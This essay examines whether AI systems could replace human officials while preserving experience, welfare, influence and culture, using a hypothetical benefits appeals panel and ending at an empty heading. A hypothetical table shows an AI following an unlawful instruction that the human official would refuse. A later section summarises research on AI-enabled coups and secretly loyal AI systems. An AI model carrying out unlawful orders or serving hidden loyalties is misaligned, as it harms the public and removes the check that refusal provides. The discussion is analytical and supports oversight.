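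The people in Block's case act out the organization of a brain, and no real country is organized like that. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) argues from a country as it is. It addresses materialists, who hold that people are conscious because the matter in them is organized the right way. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and Schwitzgebel thinks they should also accept that some strange but intelligent aliens would be. One species has a brain distributed over a thousand detachable tentacles, which communicate by light. Another looks like a woolly mammoth and has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. The mammoth-like aliens appreciate Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist who accepts all of this has no principled reason to deny that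 the United States is conscious.

Part of his case is a rough count. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If just 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, the country has

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

connections of its own. Schwitzgebel grants that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download presumably isn't conscious. But the country also uses the information: it counts its own population, watches for asteroids and negotiates with other countries. He isn't sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't.

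Chalmers suggested an explanation to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, that a country's abilities may come mostly from those of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. Schwitzgebel answers that the same could be true of conscious animals. For example, a rabbit's visual system might detect a snake largely by itself and then pass the result to the rest of the brain.

List finds the suggestion more convincing and connects it to integrated information theory. According to this theory, which remains controversial, a system is more conscious the harder it is to divide into parts that don't affect each other. To measure this, split the system into two groups of parts, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes:

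EI(B→A) = H(A′ | A),

where A′ is the next state of A and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two results. The system is highly integrated if the total is large even for the split that divides it most cleanly, after allowing for the size of the groups. Companies and states divide easily, because their departments mostly run themselves. Even if half of a board of directors started acting at random, the other half would probably carry on in a fairly orderly way. List concludes that what it is like to be a group agent may well be "(close to) nothing."

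If he is right, the original group had almost no experience to preserve, and an isomorph with AI occupants would have almost none either. If Schwitzgebel is right, there is something to preserve, but Fading Qualia is harder to apply to a nation than to a brain. Joe, the half-silicon man in that argument, seems absurd because he sincerely insists that he sees bright red when he sees a tepid pink. No spokesperson reports what the United States experiences, so its experience could fade without anyone being wrong about it, and the argument would lack the absurdity it depends on.

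Integrated information theory postulates that when one system is nested inside another, only the more integrated of them is conscious. In a group of human beings, that is presumably each member and not the group. If AI systems with very little integration replaced the members, the group might be more integrated than anything inside it, with the odd result that it could start to be conscious because its members weren't. Schwitzgebel objects to this sort of dependence. In a big enough election, he says, the postulate could allow one extra mail-in ballot to make the nation more integrated than its voters, who would all lose consciousness at once. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists a different way to avoid concluding that the nation is conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* Schwitzgebel objects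 that this also makes a group's experience depend on structural details inside its members. If any view like this is correct, replacing a group's members could change what the group experiences even if every role worked as before.

### The welfare of the members

Block allows that the little workers in his examples might be bored at some times and excited at others. Suppose the billion people in China spend their hour enjoying the novelty, then do it again when they are cold, tired and forced to be there by soldiers. The second hour is much worse for them, but as long as each person sends the right signals, the organization of the whole is the same both times. If Chalmers is right, the whole also has the same experience both times, and it would have that experience again if machines that felt nothing sent the signals.

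So even if the neuron argument is sound, it supports a conclusion only about the whole system, not its parts. This doesn't matter for a brain, because nobody thinks a neuron has a life of its own to lose. But when a ministry replaces an official, her life continues, and it can still go well or badly. Most of what is good or bad about a society happens to its members, and they are the parts that a handover replaces.

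What happens to the man with the back injury depends on how far the handover goes. Block notes that whoever describes a system chooses what counts as its inputs and outputs. If the system is the appeals panel, the man is outside it and his appeal is an input. A perfect isomorph of the panel would treat him exactly as the human panel would, so he loses nothing. If the system is the whole society, he is one of its parts, and an AI could take over the role of claimant too. It would file the form, attend the hearing and win, and the payment would arrive on time. The organization would be intact, but no one would benefit from the money. Preserving the organization therefore protects people only while they still receive what it provides, and they would stop receiving it if every role were handed over.

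The neuron argument would apply to each person separately if society were described in enough detail that each AI had to reproduce its predecessor neuron by neuron. Each AI would then be a functional isomorph of a person and, if Chalmers is right, would have that person's experiences. But this would require copying every brain, and by Schwitzgebel's figures the United States contains about 3 × 10¹⁹ neurons. An AI that reads files and votes as the official did is nothing like a copy of her brain.

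Even an exact copy would not secure the official's own welfare. In the surgery, chips replace neurons inside a single patient, and no second patient is created. After the ministry installs a copy of the official, there are two of them, one on the panel and one at home. The copy may benefit from enjoying the work, but that doesn't help the woman who lost her job.

### Human influence

People have influence over events to the extent that events would go differently if people wanted or chose differently. They can lose this influence while the organization stays the same. In the equations that specify an organization, each of the n components is a position, such as a seat on the panel, and the equations don't specify who holds it. If AI systems fill all n positions, the functions can stay the same, and each position will have the same power over the outcome as before. But people can then affect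 events only through x, the input from outside. They may keep a good deal of influence if that input has a lot of weight, as in an election whose result still binds the government, but they lose nearly all of their influence if the input has little weight.

Suppose the retired official hurts her back and comes to think the panel has been too hard on people in pain. If she still had her seat, a few close cases might go the other way. The AI that replaced her still responds to files and hearings just as she would have on her last day, but her accident isn't in any of the files. Its votes may match what she would want for a while, but they no longer depend on what she wants.

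The ministry could fix this by having the AI ask her opinion before each vote. But that would create a link from a retired woman to the panel, so the organization would no longer be the same. In a full handover, people may keep their influence only if someone deliberately changes how the society works.

Human influence needs humans by definition, but people also have practical and personal reasons to want to keep it. A men's choir needs men by definition too, and perhaps nobody should mind if a woman joins and it stops being one. Influence, however, lets people correct decisions that harm them, including when officials have misjudged what is good for them. Some people also want a say in how they live even when someone else would choose just as well. An isomorph might reproduce every decision they would have made up to the handover and still leave them no way to act on a later change of mind.

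### Shared values and culture

The result for culture is mixed. If holding a value means being disposed to praise, punish and teach certain things, AIs that took over people's roles with the same dispositions would hold the same values and pass them on to newcomers as people did. Laws, stories and styles of argument could all continue.

Other parts of culture are more like digestion, such as a wedding feast, which needs guests who eat. A veteran's speech on a day of remembrance is more like the memory that Block's duplicate lacks, because an AI could give the same speech word for word but was never in the war. Losing the speaker's first-hand experience may not be very serious, since cultures regularly outlive everyone who witnessed the events they commemorate, as when a grandchild who wasn't in the war reads out the veteran's letters.

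Values can also outlast the people or things they concern. A society with AI in every role might still declare that every child deserves a good teacher, and debate the school budget each spring, when there were no children left. Hanson, who welcomes AIs as heirs to our culture, might reasonably say that they had inherited much of it. Someone who valued good teaching for what it did for children would say that it no longer had a purpose.

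### Whether AI welfare could take the place of human welfare

The AIs that fill these roles might have welfare of their own. If so, the society might still contain plenty of happiness after the handover, though none of it would be human. Mogensen cites Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's suggestion that digital minds could have superhuman capacities for both well-being and ill-being, so AI welfare could matter enormously.

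Someone who relies on this has to show that the occupants can feel anything, and doing the job well isn't enough to show it. Pelczar arranges views of machine minds by how much they demand. At the strict end is the view, which Pelczar attributes to Block, that only a living organism could have a mind comparable to a human one. Mainstream functionalists are less strict, but they think a robot could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind if the processing between its inputs and outputs were of the wrong kind. Pelczar defends the more generous view that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do has the same mental life as you, whatever processing happens in between.

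Even Pelczar's standard requires much more than doing an official's job well. It covers everything a brain would do in response to every pattern of sensory signals, so the AI would have to match the official's reaction to a stubbed toe as well as to a doctor's letter. An AI that matches only her votes and reasons doesn't meet that standard. It might still be conscious because of how it works inside, but showing that would require a theory of consciousness and an examination of the system.

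An AI that could feel might also be miserable, and asking it would be of limited use if it were chosen for behaving like its predecessor. If the official used to tell everyone she loved her job, an AI that reproduced her behavior at work would say so too, whether it loved the job, hated it or felt nothing.

Even if someone showed that the AI occupants were happy, whether their happiness could replace that of human beings would be a moral question. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, regardless of whose it is. Suppose one world has ten billion people with a welfare of 5 each, and another has twenty billion AI systems with a welfare of 8 each. The totals are 50 billion and 160 billion, so a total utilitarian who had to choose between the two would prefer the world of AI systems. A world with both populations would be better still, at 210 billion, so the view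 favors replacement only if the people would use up resources that could produce more welfare elsewhere.

Some people reject replacement because they prefer their own kind, much as they prefer their own families. They accept that AI welfare could count, and they don't claim that human biology has a special value that any impartial observer would recognize. A mother would not exchange her child for a kinder and happier one, and she wouldn't think she owed anyone a theory of value to justify refusing. These people can accept even large changes to humanity over many generations, provided that each generation matters for its own sake and approves of the one it is raising. They object to a process in which one population is replaced because another scores higher.

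A critic who favors impartiality can answer that people are also born with a tendency to distrust outsiders and do well to resist it. So a preference isn't justified just because it comes naturally. But partiality toward one's family, within limits, has held up much better under reflection than hostility toward strangers. A father may spend his evenings helping his own daughter with her homework, but he may not steal the neighbors' food to feed her. By the same reasoning, people may refuse to make way for happier AI systems, but they may not torment AI systems that can suffer.

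Not all impartial views favor replacement. Some philosophers think that failing to create someone wrongs nobody, however happy that person would have been. On this view, we wrong nobody by not building AI systems, but people already alive have a strong complaint against being replaced if they don't want to be.

Nothing that a perfect isomorph is guaranteed to preserve will satisfy someone who cares about human beings in particular. It might satisfy a total utilitarian, who would first need to know how the AIs in the new roles feel. Even if the AIs did everything their human predecessors did, that would not settle how they feel.

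## Checking one role: does the AI do what the person did?

Suppose the ministry wants to give a retiring official's seat on the appeals panel to an AI. As a test, it gives the AI the files and hearing transcripts from her last 1,000 appeals, and the AI votes as she did every time. But to do the same job in the sense the neuron argument requires, the AI must also vote as she would have in cases that never came up.

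### Cases that never came up

Each chip in the neuron argument performs what Chalmers calls "precisely the same local function" as the neuron it replaces. He explained how much such a match requires in a reply to Hilary Putnam, a philosopher who had argued that even a rock runs every simple program.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's reasoning using a program that just alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing, so over seven minutes we can label all its states in the odd minutes A and all those in the even minutes B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the program would.

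Chalmers answers that the rock has matched only a single run, or "trace," of the program. If a truck had driven past in the fourth minute, the rock might have ended up in a physical state with no label. The program may also have states that this run never reached, such as a state C that always leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. To carry out a program, a system has to obey every rule in the program's table. For a program with inputs, each rule has the form

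(S, I) → (S′, O′),

which means that if the system were in internal state S and received input I, it would reliably move to state S′ and produce output O′. This is the counterfactual requirement: the rules must hold for every state and input in the table, including those that never occur.

The official's 1,000 decisions are a trace in this sense. The table below is a very simplified description of her, with invented cases and counts.

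| Her state | What reaches her | What she does, and her next state | What the AI does | Times in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the job | An appeal with strong medical evidence | Votes to allow it; stays settled | The same | 620 |
| Settled in the job | An appeal with weak medical evidence | Votes to dismiss it; stays settled | The same | 380 |
| Settled in the job | A late appeal from a man who spent the whole appeal period in a coma, which the rules don't mention | Votes to hear it and asks the ministry to amend the rules; stays settled | Votes to dismiss it as late | 0 |
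| Settled in the job | An unlawful instruction to dismiss all back-injury appeals until the budget year ends | Refuses in writing; becomes ready to leave | Follows it | 0 |
| Ready to leave | The same instruction again | Threatens to resign and tell parliament why | Follows it | 0 |

The AI differs from her in every row with a zero, and the ministry couldn't have discovered this from her record. The AI has no state that corresponds to being ready to leave.

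The perfect score on 1,000 appeals means the ministry can be fairly confident that the AI would disagree with her on fewer than 3 ordinary appeals in 1,000. If the AI would disagree on some fraction p of ordinary appeals, the chance that it agrees on 1,000 in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. This holds only for appeals that arrive in roughly the same mix as before. An unlawful instruction isn't an appeal, so testing the AI on 10,000 more appeals wouldn't show how it would respond to such an instruction.

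The ministry also could not test every row of a realistic table. Chalmers points out that a system with 1,000 components, each with ten possible states, has to satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts about the case and the official's state determined her vote, the table would have 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Her 1,000 decisions could cover at most a thousandth of them.

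Nobody tested the official this way either. The minister appointed her on the assumption that a trained person with a good reputation would probably behave decently in situations nobody had listed. People have thousands of years of experience making such guesses about one another, but only a few years' experience making them about AI systems, which may reach the same answers in a very different way.

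In an office, rules matter even if they never come into play. A minister who knows that the official would refuse an unlawful instruction has a good reason not to send one. The official's willingness to refuse may be why the record contains no such instructions, and they may start to arrive once the AI replaces her. In the philosophy of mind, Bishop (2002) presses a version of the objection that unused rules should not matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* argues that over a limited period every open system, even a rock, matches the trace of a program, and concludes that no account of function can explain feelings. The effect on the minister does not depend on whether Bishop is right.

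A human successor wouldn't match her in every row either, so it is fairer to compare the AI with the range of people who could plausibly have got the seat. If most of them would hear the man who had been in a coma, and nearly all would balk at the instruction, then an AI that does neither is outside that range, even if it votes like a typical official on ordinary days.

### How well language models stand in for people

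Researchers have often compared people with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because many would like to use models instead of paid survey respondents. They tell a model to answer as a certain person would, then check its answers against those of real people.

Some tests of whether AI responds as people do have had good results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a replication effort in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. An official's judgment involves many interactions. For example, how much a late form should count against someone depends on why it was late.

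GPT-4 has also predicted the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, ask how much of this success a far cruder prediction could have achieved. Suppose an experiment shifts people's opinions by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and a prediction counts as a match if it is reliably within 0.20 of the truth. Someone who predicts no effect in every experiment gets a match here, because

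0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13,

which is less than 0.20. By this standard GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but a prediction of zero would have matched 42 of those 58. The remaining 16 are better evidence, since a model that ignored what the experimenters did would have been expected to get fewer than two of them by luck.

The ministry's test has the same weakness if most of its 1,000 appeals were easy. Agreeing with the official is weak evidence that the AI can do what she did if almost anyone would have agreed with her. A more informative test would use the appeals on which she outvoted or persuaded a colleague.

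Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about climate change and social norms. The model received each participant's earlier answers and simulated that person's responses with and without the information the experimenters had supplied. The simulated effect of the information matched the real one on three of four measures of intentions, but a prediction of no effect would also have matched all three. On an index of beliefs about social norms, the information moved real people by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated people by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The researchers chose to emphasize this index only after seeing the results, so the finding needs a fresh test.

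A model can also give realistic answers and still be wrong about what would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging climate action. On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of simple statistical models. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by roughly 9 points, compared with 4 for the statistical models. Across countries, the correlation between error in predicting answers and error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

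Li and Ji then ran a test much like the ministry's. Using only people who had received no intervention, they looked for the prompt that made each model's answers most realistic. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error about people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This was partly because the simulated people were too consistent. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with action, while one model's simulated people showed a correlation of 0.39, which rose to 0.75 with a different prompt. All three models were small and are now old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current models, but choosing a replacement by its fit to ordinary cases is still risky.

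A model might do better with more information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins," language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. An earlier study had reported that such twins reproduced people's answers 88% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked the same questions again. Peng and colleagues gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. The twins scored 75% for accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The same model scored 73% without any information about the person, and random answers scored 63%.

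The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Similarly, an AI that had read everything the official ever wrote might vote much as the underlying model would in anybody's seat. But applying written rules to a file leaves less room for personality than answering a survey about taxes or shopping, so the AI would probably match her more often than the twins matched their humans.

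*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) also suggests that narrow tasks are easier. It compared 3,200 people with four models from 2023 that answered as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Asked what life in America is like for someone with impaired vision, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration as a visually impaired person, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. But this problem didn't appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

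The models also gave less varied answers than each group's members did. GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions on a question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, and they leave open whether other kinds of training would help. The digital twins show that at least the lack of variety has persisted in newer models. On the appeals panel, an AI with a stereotyped idea of back pain might disbelieve a man who says he can garden for an hour but can't sit at a desk.

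Crises are closer than surveys to the rows with zeros in them. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a war game in which 214 national security experts worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. OpenAI models then simulated the teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated the players' discussions, they produced what the researchers call "farcical harmony," which suggests that models may do poorly on a panel whose members are supposed to argue with one another.

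In all these studies the models were given the task of imitating people. An AI on the panel would have the task of deciding appeals well, and some of its differences from the official might be improvements. For example, it might read the last file of the afternoon as carefully as the first. That could be an excellent reason to appoint it, but the neuron argument doesn't cover improvements.

### From officials to software

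Governments were automating officials' decisions long before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials who had once dealt with citizens and judged their cases began filling in forms on a screen, and later the software made most individual decisions. Discretion, the freedom to judge a case on its merits, moved to the people who turned the law into software. These designers have to decide in advance how to treat every late form, without meeting the people who send them, such as someone who missed the deadline because he was in a coma.

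When a case comes up that nobody foresaw, software of this kind still produces an answer, but one that nobody intended. A language model is more flexible and could read the hospital's letter, identify why the appeal was late and propose an exception. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions, so people far from the hearing still strongly influence the decision, and they may not know how their choices will affect such a case until it arrives.

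Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when software takes over only part of an official's job. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her tax record would show A$19,500 for the year. The scheme could divide this by 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned A$750 in each one, and bill her for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

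Before Robodebt, an official would usually have investigated the mismatch, perhaps by asking her employer for pay records. The scheme instead made her prove that she didn't owe the money. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." According to the Federal Court, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

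Robodebt was simple automation that matched records and divided by 26, so it isn't evidence of how accurately a present-day AI would judge a benefits case. A language model might even be good at the work the scheme left out, such as writing to the employer and noticing from the payslips that the woman stopped work in December. But Robodebt does show that a government can automate the cheapest part of a role, drop the rest, and go on treating the result as if the whole job had been done.

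The scheme also suggests that keeping people in their posts isn't enough, because a refusal protects the public only if somebody has to respond to it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, took her objections as high as the head of her department. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in court, and it kept averaging in other people's cases. These people did much what the official in the table does, but the scheme still lasted until 2019.

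### Refusing an order

Job descriptions rarely mention refusal, but the possibility that people will refuse orders has limited what those in power can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might need hardly anyone's consent. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, sometimes secretly, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. A benefits appeal is very different from a coup, but in both cases someone who gives an unlawful order needs others to carry it out.

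*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes a similar argument about courts, universities and the press. Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions adapt because the people inside them can question a rule, apply it only where it makes sense, or resist it, and that automation removes these opportunities. One of their examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and disobeyed orders by not passing it on. Whistleblowers similarly risk their jobs. Hartzog and Silbey write that AI systems have "no skin in the game" and no reason to challenge their superiors.

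Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied by asking what AI is supposed to be worse than. In an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Robodebt supports him, since the institutions involved failed even though many people worked in them. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are mainly concerned with the norms that hold institutions together. But he adds that respect for those norms was declining before AI.

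For a single seat on the panel, Perlman is right to compare the AI with the people who would really have sat there, some of whom would have followed the unlawful instruction. But comparing it with the average official would be too generous to the AI. On a panel of three, one member who refuses can be enough to alert the appellants and the newspapers, whereas three seats filled by the same AI model would probably all refuse or all comply.

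Hartzog and Silbey also underestimate what AI systems can do. Chatbots refuse requests every day because their developers trained them to, and similar training might make AI systems refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this approach. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue more generally that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users ask them to.

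An AI that refused unlawful orders could be more dependable than a person, because it has no mortgage to pay or promotion to lose. The ministry, or preferably someone independent of it, could also test the AI on the rare cases before it heard any appeals, by sending it thousands of invented instructions, some lawful and some not. Nobody could do that with the official. If the AI behaved in office as it did in the tests, people would know far more about those rows of its table than they knew about hers.

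Instructions that look harmless are the hardest to rehearse. Suppose the ministry tells the panel to ignore any doctor's letter more than 30 days old. This looks like a rule about fresh evidence, but appellants usually wait two months for a hearing, so the panel would ignore the letters most of them had sent in with their appeals. An official who met the appellants would probably notice the problem within a week. An AI could notice it too, but only if it looked for patterns across cases and had somewhere to report them.

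Resigning is harder to reproduce. When the official threatens to resign, she risks her salary, so parliament has reason to believe that she thinks something is badly wrong. An AI can block the instruction by refusing, but it loses nothing by doing so, so its refusal is weaker evidence of how serious the problem is. Designers could compensate by having the AI report every refusal directly to a court or an auditor. That might protect appellants better than the old arrangement did, but it adds a connection that the official didn't have, so the neuron argument wouldn't apply.

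It also matters who can change the AI's instructions. If the ministry controls them, it can remove the refusal one day and send the unlawful order the next. To prevent this, a court or parliament would have to approve any change. The old panel didn't need that safeguard, because although the minister could replace an official who refused, nobody could quickly change what she would refuse to do.

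## Checking how the replaced roles work together

Suppose the ministry finds an AI that makes fewer mistakes than the officials on the appeals panel and also does well on the rare cases. Giving this AI more than one seat could still make the panel worse. The panel decides by majority, so its accuracy depends on how often two members are wrong about the same appeal, and no test of a single member can measure that.

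### Three seats and one model

Say each of the three officials gets 10% of appeals wrong, and one official's mistake on a case makes a colleague's mistake no more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two officials are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The panel therefore errs on 2.8% of appeals. Now the ministry replaces one official with an AI that errs on 5%. The majority is wrong when both officials err and the AI doesn't, when the AI and one official err, or when all three do:

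0.1² × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.019.

The panel has improved, so the ministry gives a second seat to another copy of the same AI. Both copies read the same file and make the same mistakes. Since they always vote together, they always win, and the panel is now wrong exactly as often as the AI is, on 5.0% of appeals. Replacing the last official leaves the figure at 5.0%. Three AIs that were just as accurate but erred independently would be wrong together on only 0.7%, so the harm comes from sharing a model. (Real copies of a language model can disagree on close cases, because they usually choose their words partly at random, but they share whatever the model has systematically wrong.)

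| Panel | Majority error | Wrong decisions in 10,000 appeals | Wrong decisions that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officials | 2.8% | 280 | 10 |
| One AI and two officials | 1.9% | 190 | 5 |
| Two copies of one AI and one official | 5.0% | 500 | 50 |
| Three copies of one AI | 5.0% | 500 | 500 |
| Three AIs with independent errors | 0.7% | 73 | About 1 |

The last column matters to anyone who loses an appeal. If the panel wrongly dismisses the appeal of the man with the back injury by two votes to one, he knows that one member agreed with him, and his lawyer can quote the dissent in court. On the original panel, 270 of the 280 wrong decisions come with a dissent. With three copies of one AI, none do. A minister who sees that the panel always agrees may also conclude that its cases are easy.

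The official who sits with two copies reads the files, attends the hearings and votes, but her vote can't change any decision. Although two votes out of three still formally settle each case, in practice the panel works like the one where the chair decides and the other two sign.

This can't happen to Chalmers's patient, because if every chip responds exactly as its neuron would have and all the links stay the same, the whole brain must respond as before. The ministry's AI passed a weaker test, since an error rate doesn't show which cases the AI gets wrong. If each replacement had been wrong about exactly the appeals its predecessor would have got wrong, the panel's error rate would have stayed at 2.8%, but no ministry would order an AI with the old official's mistakes built in. One occupant can fill several roles, as Chalmers's single tiny person does, if it keeps track of each role separately,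 but three copies of one AI keep no record of how three different officials would have voted.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The ministry could buy its three AIs from three companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 400 pairs. Individually, they were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

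The majority vote of the three models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely better than the average model's 92%. If the three had made their errors independently, each on 8% of the pairs, the majority would have been wrong on about 1.8% rather than 6.7%. On 300 pairs from a second data set, about safety, the majority was right less often (68%) than the average model (71%).

If two AIs on the appeals panel each erred on 5% of cases and their errors had this correlation, both would be wrong on

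0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9% of appeals. With one official whose errors were independent of theirs, the panel's majority error would be about 3.3%. That is better than the 5.0% for two copies of one AI, but with independent AIs it would be 1.2%. Buying from different companies therefore gets the ministry a little under half of the benefit it might expect.

Choosing the most accurate models doesn't solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models had much less in common with weaker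 ones, but adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first data set. The three strong models from different companies still did better.

Legal questions show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. For example, a few questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received. A real panel can have the same problem if the hospital's letter is missing from the file.

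Researchers often summarize correlation as a number of effective votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. The three strong models in Hossain and colleagues' test come to about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine somewhat older models from seven families. Their average correlation on the main task was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more such models wouldn't help much, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

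An average correlation can also understate how often all the systems fail at once. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models in a large test missed the same 5.2% of a set of math problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. This result rests on just 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain. For a country that relies on many AI systems, how often they all fail together may matter more than how often any two do.

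### Why separate employers choose the same system

A ministry might use one model in three roles to save trouble. Algorithmic monoculture means many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how competing organizations can end up sharing a model even when each is free to choose and would be better off if none of them used it.

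In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. If both use their own judgment, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare these two cases to the options of a committee that has made one hire and can either take the next name on its list or meet again tomorrow and rank everyone afresh.

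They prove that under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, even though both would hire better people if neither adopted it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first has used a less accurate ranking.

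For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. Each firm's own ranking and the algorithm's ranking both follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

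| | Firm 2 uses its own judgment | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its own judgment | 1.241 each | Firm 1: 1.229; Firm 2: 1.277 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1: 1.277; Firm 2: 1.229 | 1.236 each |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each gets 1.236 instead of 1.241, even though neither firm has made a mistake and the algorithm is better than either firm's own judgment.

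The loss in this example is under half of one percent, and other research suggests that such losses have limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

### Whether human panels are any better

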